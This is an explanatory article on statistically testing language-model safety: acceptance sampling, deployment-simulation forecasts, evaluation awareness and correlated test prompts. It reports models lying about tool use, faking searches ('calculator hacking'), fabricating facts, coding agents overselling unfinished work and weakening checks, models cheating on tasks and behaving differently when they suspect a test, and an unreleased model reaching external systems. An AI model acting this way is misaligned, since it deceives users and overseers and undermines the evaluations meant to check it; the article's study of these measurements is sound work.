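The factory analogy works well for AI output that already exists. Pan's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* applies it to software agents that write code. One lot might be all the code changes that a single automated workflow proposed in a week. A person reviews a random sample, and if it contains too many defects, someone reviews every remaining change. Pan advises against putting different workflows in one lot, because each has its own defect rate.

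A chatbot release has no such batch, because the responses users will receive do not yet exist when the developer decides. The developer is instead judging a process, in which a particular model, with its instructions, settings and filters, answers a stated mix of conversations. The result applies only to that combination.

Inspecting half of a finite lot settles the quality of that half, and inspecting all of it removes the uncertainty completely. No test of a model covers any share of its future responses, so only the absolute size of the sample matters. Factory sampling also has a problem when the test destroys the items. According to the paper on destructive observations, plans under the standard ISO 2859-2 judge the whole lot, including the sample, but the buyer receives only the rest. The paper found no existing plan that limited the risk for the remaining items. The developer of a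 language model doesn't have this problem, because generating a test response uses up nothing.

Rejection also works differently for AI models. A manufacturer can inspect a rejected lot item by item and ship the good items, but a model developer can't remove bad responses in advance. The developer has to retrain the model, restrict its use or add a filter that checks each response as the model produces it. Such a filter comes closest to inspecting every item, but it makes mistakes too.

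The analogy between testing a model and inspecting a delivery is weakest when one fault affects every copy. We can learn little from a badly made bullet about bullets from another machine, but a prompt that causes a violation in one copy of a model is just as likely to cause it in every other copy. Testing a model is therefore more like approving a new aircraft design than inspecting a delivery.

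### Testing again after a failure

A model that fails a test may simply have been unlucky, so a ban on retesting would waste good models. But repeated tests also give a bad model more chances. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If the ten tests are all of the same model, the developer should combine them, because reporting only the one clean test would hide most of the evidence. Together the tests contain 3 million responses. A plan with a 5% consumer's risk would allow at most 20 violations in that many responses, while a model with a violation rate at the limit would produce about 30 on average.

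If the developer retrains the model after each failure, the earlier results no longer count and the tests can't be combined. The 40% figure still applies if none of the repairs makes a difference. One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. With ten tests at 0.5% each, every test needs about 530,000 clean responses instead of 300,000. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* applies the same correction to 20 candidate settings of a system that declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Each candidate has to pass at one-twentieth of the total error, so the error limit still holds when the best one is chosen afterwards. With 20 candidate models and a limit of 1 in 100,000, each model would need about 600,000 clean responses, double the usual number.

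A developer who doesn't know how many tests they will need can halve the permitted error each time, allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs about 369,000 clean responses, and each later test needs about 69,000 more than the one before.

None of these corrections works if the developer trains the model on the test prompts. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* requires the candidates to be independent of the test data, and retraining on failed cases breaks this condition. Suppose a model produces three violations on 300,000 test prompts, and the developer trains it to answer those three safely. If the training changes nothing else, a second run on the same prompts will probably produce no violations, even though the violation rate on new prompts has barely changed. The repair may well help with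 similar prompts, but measuring how much requires a fresh sample. The developer can still use the failed prompts to check that old faults haven't returned, as long as that check is kept separate from the rate estimate.

### Can inspection make a model safe?

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming told manufacturers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". A better process prevents defects that inspection can only find after they are made. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, applies his advice to AI. It argues that test suites, output filters and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are forms of inspection, and that developers should change the conditions inside the model that produce failures. The essay promotes its author's own method for doing this without giving test results,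 but the objection to relying on inspection does not depend on that method.

A mathematical argument supports Deming's view. If a factory's process is stable and its defect rate is already known, the number of defects in a sample gives no information about the rest of the lot, because each item is like a separate toss of the same coin. Rejecting lots with unlucky samples would then cost money without improving the quality of the lots that pass.

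The argument has less force for a new model, because its violation rate isn't known. Testing is a way to learn about the process itself, and a developer who has used training to try to prevent a failure still needs evidence that it worked. But Deming's advice is right about the source of improvement, because an acceptance plan can block a bad model but can't lower any model's violation rate.

Dodge didn't regard inspection as a substitute for process control either. In a 1942 statement that NIST quotes, he described a system that protected consumers and encouraged producers to control their processes by inspecting more severely when quality was poor. Military Standard 105 likewise tightened inspection after bad results and relaxed it after a good record. This principle is harder to apply to language models, because a factory sends a steady stream of similar lots, while a new model may behave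 quite differently from the last one. A good record for earlier models is therefore weak grounds for a smaller test.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly argues that evidence about a system's design, measures to contain failures and monitoring after release can complement testing, provided that the developer states what each contributes. It also notes that more test cases cannot correct an unrepresentative sample or a biased judge.

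### Published limits

Some numerical limits exist, but they apply to difficult test questions rather than ordinary use. China's technical document TC260-003, issued in 2024 for generative AI services, requires a pass rate of at least 90% on a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. In its August 2025 risk management framework, the AI company xAI set a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons.

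The Chinese rule can be read as an acceptance plan that allows 100 failures in 1,000 questions. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would pass slightly more than half the time. Reducing this probability, called the consumer's risk, to 5% would mean allowing only about 84 failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* argues that acceptance should depend on whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the system meets the criterion, and that a favourable observed rate may not be enough.

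To convert such a limit into a violation rate in use, the developer would need to know how common the difficult queries are. If 1 message in 100,000 were a restricted query and a model answered 1 in 20 of those queries, the violation rate over all messages would be 1 in 2 million.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with a weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. These thresholds determine when safeguards are necessary, but not how often they may fail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of a highly capable model be "sufficiently minimized" before release, and leaves that judgement to the company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group.

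The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, called on OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run can continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk common in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term goal, and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

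## How can test conversations be made to resemble real use?

An acceptance plan bounds the violation rate only for the mix of conversations that the developer tested. The bound carries over to real use only if that mix matches the mix of conversations after release, which nobody has seen at the time of testing. Developers often write test prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or collect real prompts that made earlier models fail. OpenAI now also replays a random sample of conversations with its previous model, which comes much closer to real use.

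### Why difficult prompts give the wrong rate

If the tester draws prompts from some other distribution $Q$, plain Monte Carlo estimates

$$p_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,p(x)$$

instead of the violation rate $p$ under the deployment distribution. With difficult prompts, the figure is usually far too high. This would do little harm if it were always, say, 100 times too high, because the developer could divide by 100. But the factor depends on the model's failure probability on every prompt, so it differs between kinds of violation and between models.

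The ratio of the failure rate on OpenAI's difficult prompts to the rate in real use varies widely. In the rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, it was about 60 for sexual content, 330 for harassment and 1,200 for violence. The ratio can also change enough between models to hide a rise in real failures. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts about hate fell from 11.7% to 5.7%, while the rate of hateful responses in real use rose from 11 to 39 per 100,000.

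GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on difficult prompts about non-violent crime, yet it produced 11 such violations per 100,000 responses in real use. One likely reason is that developers train new models to handle the failures they already know about.

Handwritten and synthetic prompts have a different weakness because the tester has to think of the failure first. If $Q(x)$ is zero for every prompt that causes a failure, no amount of testing will find it. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and was not tracking it when it first appeared.

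Difficult prompts still work better than everyday conversations for detecting severe failures that everyday conversations almost never provoke, and OpenAI continues to use them for this.

### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation starts from real conversations with the model that is already in use. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent traffic and delete everything that came after each message in its conversation. They remove account details and identifiable information beforehand. The unreleased model then writes the next response in an environment built to resemble the real product.

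Next, an automated audit searches the new responses for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The team adds any that the audit finds to the list, freezes the grading instructions and counts the violations. It uses the share of responses that are violations directly as the forecast. If the company releases the model, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares their violation rate with the forecast.

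The replay covers only one response per conversation, and any earlier replies come from the old model, so it misses the effects of users adapting to the new model. For instance, if the new model complied more easily under pressure, users might push for more, and the replay would not contain those later requests. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

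For the main study, the team used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of four models. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the starting point, which left three releases to forecast. The team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for each release, for a total of 60 forecasts.

The sample left out much of ChatGPT's use and all use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history), business accounts on the Enterprise plan, OpenAI's own staff and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts and the real rates both cover only this filtered traffic, so their close agreement is no evidence about the rest. For example, if people who want forbidden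 material prefer Temporary Chats, the violation rate across all of ChatGPT would be higher than both the forecast and the real rate in the sample.

Sample size sets another limit. OpenAI's floor of 1 in 200,000 messages is the rate at which a sample of 200,000 responses contains one violation on average. The floor for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, at about 1 in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 responses. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

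How much this proves depends on whether the audit detects everything that appears ten times. The only evidence that it does is calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release. But the team ran this check after the release, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misbehaviour in the study.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first predicted failure rates in real use from failure rates on OpenAI's difficult prompts. The team did this by fitting a line on logarithmic scales to the results of the three earlier models, separately for each category. The second method assumed that the new model would have the same rates as the previous model.

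A developer's most basic question is whether a violation will become more or less common. Nine categories of forbidden content had difficult prompts, giving 27 changes in violation rate over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts for 7. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

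The 12-to-7 result comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right. Three concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Only four of the 13 large changes were in GPT-5.4, the one model for which the team made forecasts without knowing the real rates. The simulation was right about all four, and the difficult prompts were right about two.

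The simulation also estimated the size of each rate. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so a typical estimate of a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weak evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because some violations are always far more common than others and almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the real rates. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

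The table gives some of GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 responses. "Confirmation hacking" means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and "fabricated facts" are statements the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast | Forecast from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
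| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | – | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was most accurate for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, which would have led a developer who trusted the forecast to think the problem was solved. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

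For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $q$ against the $K$ violations found in $N$ real responses:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K \ln q + (N-K)\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

A lower score is better, because it means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The study therefore does not support the team's main hypothesis, that simulation predicts better than assuming no change. Without calculator hacking, the two methods' average scores would have been almost equal.

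Simulation did better where rates changed. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours simulation because the 11 categories are, by definition, those where a forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor. A developer also can't know until after release which categories will change that much. Still, detecting unexpected rises is the most important purpose of a safety test, and a forecast of no change can never do that.

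### How far the predictions were blind

The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been in use for weeks. The table shows the April forecasts, which the team made before anyone on it looked at the real rates on 21 April.

After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. One was in the calculation that converted results on difficult prompts into real rates. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

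Williams and colleagues tested the simulation's average advantage over difficult prompts by calculating the chance of an advantage at least as large if each category were equally likely to favour either method. This p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the data were corrected. The last figure is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The simulation had no significant advantage over the previous model's rates at any stage.

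The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had no such protection, because the team made them after both models had been in use. They make up 40 of the 60 forecasts used to calculate the correlation of 0.91.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Let $F$ be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and $R$ its real rate. Then

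$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

The two rates in $S/R$ come from the same model and the same mix of conversations, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the replay. In $F/S$, the model and the replay are the same, and only the source of the conversations differs. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, if the replay halved a rate and the older conversations raised it by half, the forecast would be 25% too low, compared with 50% from the replay alone.

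Flaws in the replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software behind ChatGPT. It has since corrected this difference.

This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result comes from successive models in one series, only months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn that it may not hold after a big change in what the model can do. Rates also change while a single model is in use, so they suspect that using only the newest conversations would have worked better than sampling from a longer period, as they did.

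### Replaying work with tools

Realistic replay is hardest for agents, which open files, run programs and send network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. A faithful replay needs the files and services as they were during the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex. They had a second language model write the result that each tool would have returned. This simulator had the record of the original session, so it could return the same result to the same command. It also had a database of past tool results, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code from the time of the session, where it could run commands safely.

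To check realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a stronger or unfamiliar judge might still tell the endings apart.

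A replay can look real and still produce too few violations, so matching the violation rates of real use is better evidence of realism than convincing transcripts. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of those in the real sessions. The same replay predicted that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories.

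OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a replay of staff Codex tasks that used the method, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among OpenAI's current methods.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't normally repeat these tests because AI companies usually cannot share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. One alternative is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let their anonymised chats be published.

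Williams and colleagues replayed the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, and was right 63.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so WildChat is a weak guide for choosing between similar models. It is surprisingly good for estimating the order of magnitude of a rate, given that the conversations were at least two years old and involved much weaker models.

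Outsiders also lack access to a model's full private reasoning, which OpenAI's judges use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for the categories of misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear how well WildChat would work for other companies' models, because all its conversations are with OpenAI's models.

Coding agents would need a different collection. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a language model to search the sessions for severe cases of overselling success, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and of weakening checks on the agent's work without permission.

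| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe weakening of checks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The same judging procedure gave rates more than ten times higher for the public sessions. The users, tasks and choice of models all differed, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. But they do show that one group's sessions can be a poor predictor of another group's rate. SWE-chat could supply material for replays, as WildChat did, but someone would first have to compare the resulting forecasts with real rates. Williams and colleagues likewise say that their WildChat result can't be assumed to hold for agents without a separate check.

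### When the model recognises a test

Even a perfectly representative sample of conversations gives the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it takes a conversation for a test. This evaluation awareness works like a sampling bias, because conversations that seem like tests to the model are more common in the evaluation than in real use.

Let $a$ be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests, and $b$ the share of real conversations that it wrongly takes for tests. Let $p_T$ be its violation rate when it thinks it is in a test and $p_R$ its rate when it thinks the conversation is real. If the conversations are otherwise alike, then

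$$\text{test rate} - \text{real rate} = (a - b)(p_T - p_R)$$

The test underestimates the failure rate if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and overestimates it if the model behaves worse. Suspicion doesn't bias the estimate if it doesn't change the model's behaviour, or if it is equally common in testing and real use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations that it had taken part in and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests, depending on the type. The ordinary tests included coding tasks, competition mathematics and tests for scheming. The model's reasoning referred to obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests often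 came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

Suppose a model commits 10 violations per 100,000 responses when it thinks a conversation is real and 1 when it suspects a test. At GPT-5.2's detection rates, the model would recognise an ordinary test 99% of the time, so the test would show 1.1 violations per 100,000 responses, compared with 9.5 in real use. If the two violation rates were swapped, the test would show 9.9, compared with 1.5 in real use. A simulated deployment would come within about 2% of the real rate in both cases.

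These detection rates probably overstate how often the model thinks about tests while it works, because the researchers asked it directly. They also monitored its private reasoning during the conversations. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The researchers also measured "metagaming", which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. It occurred in 62% and 76% of cases in the two groups, compared with 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and newer models may notice clues in a replay that GPT-5.2 missed.

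OpenAI has reported that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. In Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's researchers found that models behaved worse when they suspected a test, although many people would expect them to behave better. The researchers gave agents long tasks that included a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared the agents' decisions with those they made in similar real situations. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in real use, so the tests would have overstated their violation rates.

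Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to the models often misunderstanding what a test was for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent might mistake a test of whether it respects restrictions for a test of persistence, and try to get around the restriction.

An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed it substantially, in opposite directions. So $p_T$ depends on what the model thinks the tester wants. Some of the gap may also come from harder decisions in the tests, since real and test situations are never exactly alike.

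A small experiment with a different company's model found a bias in the other direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

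The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even in some runs without the line, so the full effect of suspicion may be larger than measured. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose flaws nobody had planted as a trap, so a low rate of cheating in obvious traps is poor evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

Knowing how often a model recognises tests is not enough to correct a violation rate. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, $p_T - p_R$ is unknown, and a reader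 cannot tell whether the model commits violations more or less often in real use than in the audit. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test and real behaviour directly.

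## What if the test conversations are not independent?

The upper limits and acceptance plans so far assume that each test response passes or fails independently of the others. In practice, many responses share a prompt, a user or an author, and such responses tend to fail together. The estimated violation rate is still right on average, but the test provides less information than the same number of independent responses would. An upper limit that ignores this is too low.

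### Where the dependence comes from

Testers often sample many responses to the same prompt. A hundred responses show fairly well how often the model fails on that prompt, but they reveal little about other prompts. The turns of one conversation can fail together because they share a user, a subject and the earlier text. Separate conversations with one user can also fail together, because people come back with the same kinds of request.

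Randomly sampling a small fraction of a large population's conversations mostly removes the dependence between conversations from the same user. If a developer draws 700,000 messages at random from a week in which users sent 18 billion, a user who sent 1,000 of them will contribute an average of 0.04 messages to the sample. Dependence is a bigger problem with a small group of volunteers or employees, because each person may supply dozens of conversations.

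Dependence is harder to see in synthetic prompts. A developer can fill 200 templates with different names and places to make 100,000 prompts, but a model that handles one version of a template safely will probably handle most others safely too. Prompts that another model wrote share that model's habits. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that people who write adversarial tests often build a series of prompts around one vulnerability.

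One study used the Hopkins statistic to measure how tightly the prompts in 15 benchmarks, or parts of benchmarks, cluster by meaning. The statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight groups. Every set scored above 0.6. In the study's tests of attacks on two small models, treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to whether prompts are independent, though, because a slight rewording can change a prompt's failure probability.

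### The design effect

Suppose a test has $k$ clusters, such as prompts, with $m$ responses in each, so that $n = km$. Score each response 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Each score has variance $p(1-p)$. If two scores from the same cluster have correlation $r$, their covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$, and a cluster contains $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different responses. The variance of a cluster's total is therefore

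$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

Adding up the $k$ independent clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the estimated rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would provide as much information. This equals $n$ when $r$ is 0, and the number of clusters when $r$ is 1, because all the responses in a cluster then have the same outcome. Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. At $r = 0.01$, the design effect is about 2 for clusters of 100 and about 101 for clusters of 10,000.

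For repeated responses to one prompt, the correlation depends on how much the failure probability varies between prompts:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p(x))}{p(1-p)}$$

When violations are rare, $r$ is very nearly the chance that a prompt that has produced one violation will produce another when repeated. It is 0 for a model that has the same low failure rate on every prompt, and 1 for a model that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. If nearly all violations come from jailbreaks that work one time in 100, $r$ is about 0.01. A developer can estimate $r$ by drawing prompts from the deployment distribution, sampling one response to each, and repeating the prompts that produced violations. If a quarter of the repeats also produce violations, $r$ is about 0.25.

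Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. He calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores with and without it. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large as the uncorrected one. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the corrected error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. On RACE-H, another reading test, the corrected error was only 1.10 times as large.

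### A clean test of 3,000 prompts

Suppose a developer samples 100 responses to each of 3,000 prompts and finds no violations. Treating the 300,000 responses as independent gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the violation rate. If the correlation $r$ between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$, and the 300,000 responses provide about as much information as 5,900 independent ones. The upper limit is then about 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher.

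For example, suppose that bad prompts fail half the time and all other prompts never fail. A hundred responses to each prompt will almost certainly expose any bad prompt in the test. But if 3,000 prompts produce no failures, we can conclude only that fewer than 1 prompt in 1,000 is bad, so the violation rate could be as high as half that, or 1 in 2,000.

Treating dependent responses as independent would also make an acceptance plan unreliable. If the plan allows no violations in 300,000 independent responses, a model with a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the responses instead come from 3,000 prompts, with 100 responses to each, a model with the same overall rate has a 94% chance of passing when it fails on half the responses to a small share of prompts and never fails on the rest.

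Miller's clustered standard error can't correct the limit here. He calculates it from the observed scores. For clusters of equal size, his formula is approximately

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{k} (v_c - \bar v)^2}$$

Here $v_c$ is the number of violations in cluster $c$, and $\bar v$ is the average number per cluster. In a test with no violations, both are zero, so the upper limit is also zero, as it is with the ordinary standard error. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for clustered errors, makes the calculation easier, but the formula still has this limitation.

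The safest alternative is to count clusters (here, prompts) instead of individual responses. If none of 3,000 prompts produces a violation in 100 responses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the share of prompts that would. When every prompt gets the same number of responses, the violation rate can't be higher than that share, so the limit also applies to the rate, however correlated the responses to a prompt are. If some prompts fail, the developer can apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of failing prompts.

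Counting clusters can change published limits considerably. OpenAI found no severity-4 behaviour when GPT-6 Astra repeated 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, which gives a limit of 0.0055% if the tasks are independent. If, for example, 2,000 employees each supplied about 27 tasks, counting employees instead of tasks would raise the limit to 0.15%. In Apollo's label test, Astra's 20,000 clean runs after a warning all came from one simulated research task. They support a low limit for that task, but they sample only one research task.

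When clusters such as conversations differ in size, the share of clusters that fail is no longer an upper bound on the failure rate per response. A few very long conversations could contain most of the violations while making up a tiny share of all conversations. The developer can instead report the failure rate per conversation, or sample responses sparsely enough that few come from the same conversation.

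### Modelling the clusters

A developer who knows something about $r$ can set a tighter limit than the cluster count allows. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's failure probability comes from a beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), with average $a/(a+b)$ and correlation $r = 1/(a+b+1)$. The chance that one prompt gives $m$ clean responses is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

Raising this to the power $k$ gives the chance of a clean test. The upper limit is the average rate at which that chance is 5%. The table shows the results of both methods for the clean test of 3,000 prompts.

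| Correlation $r$ | Equivalent independent responses | Limit from the design effect | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 151,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 0.1 | 27,500 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The beta-binomial limits are lower because the statistical model includes many prompts that cause failures only occasionally, and 100 responses would have exposed some of them. The design effect is close to the worst case for a given $r$. A test with no failures can't show which pattern is right or what $r$ is, so both have to come from other evidence, such as repeated runs of prompts that made an earlier AI model fail.

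Hierarchical models extend the idea to several levels, such as responses within prompts within topics. They use partial pooling, which means estimating each prompt's failure probability from both its own results and its group's. Suppose the group's average is 1% and one prompt has produced no violations in 100 responses. The estimate for that prompt falls to 0.01% if $r = 0.5$, where prompts differ greatly, but only to 0.5% if $r = 0.01$, where they are much more alike.

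Llewellyn and colleagues designed a hierarchical model for small samples, where the usual normal approximation is unreliable. It groups prompts by meaning, treats the number of groups as unknown and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success probability. They tested it on four sets of attacks, with 25 responses to each prompt. Its average error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods without groups.

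But their model gives every group equal weight, so it doesn't estimate a violation rate in use. Equal weights make sense for a benchmark, where a group may be large only because its author wrote many versions of one attack. In a random sample of real conversations, a group is large because users often send such prompts, and equal weights would remove that information. The model's range of uncertainty also covers only the groups in the test, so it can be too narrow as a prediction for new ones. For one set of attacks on the model Mamba-2.8B, the ordinary method estimated a success rate of 31%, with a 95% range of 22% to 40%. Their model estimated 26%, with a range of only 24% to 28%. When people grouped the prompts instead, the estimate was 20%.

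### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

If new prompts cost nothing, the developer should sample one response to each, since a repeated prompt never adds more information than a new one. Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as a response and its judging, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is about

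$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

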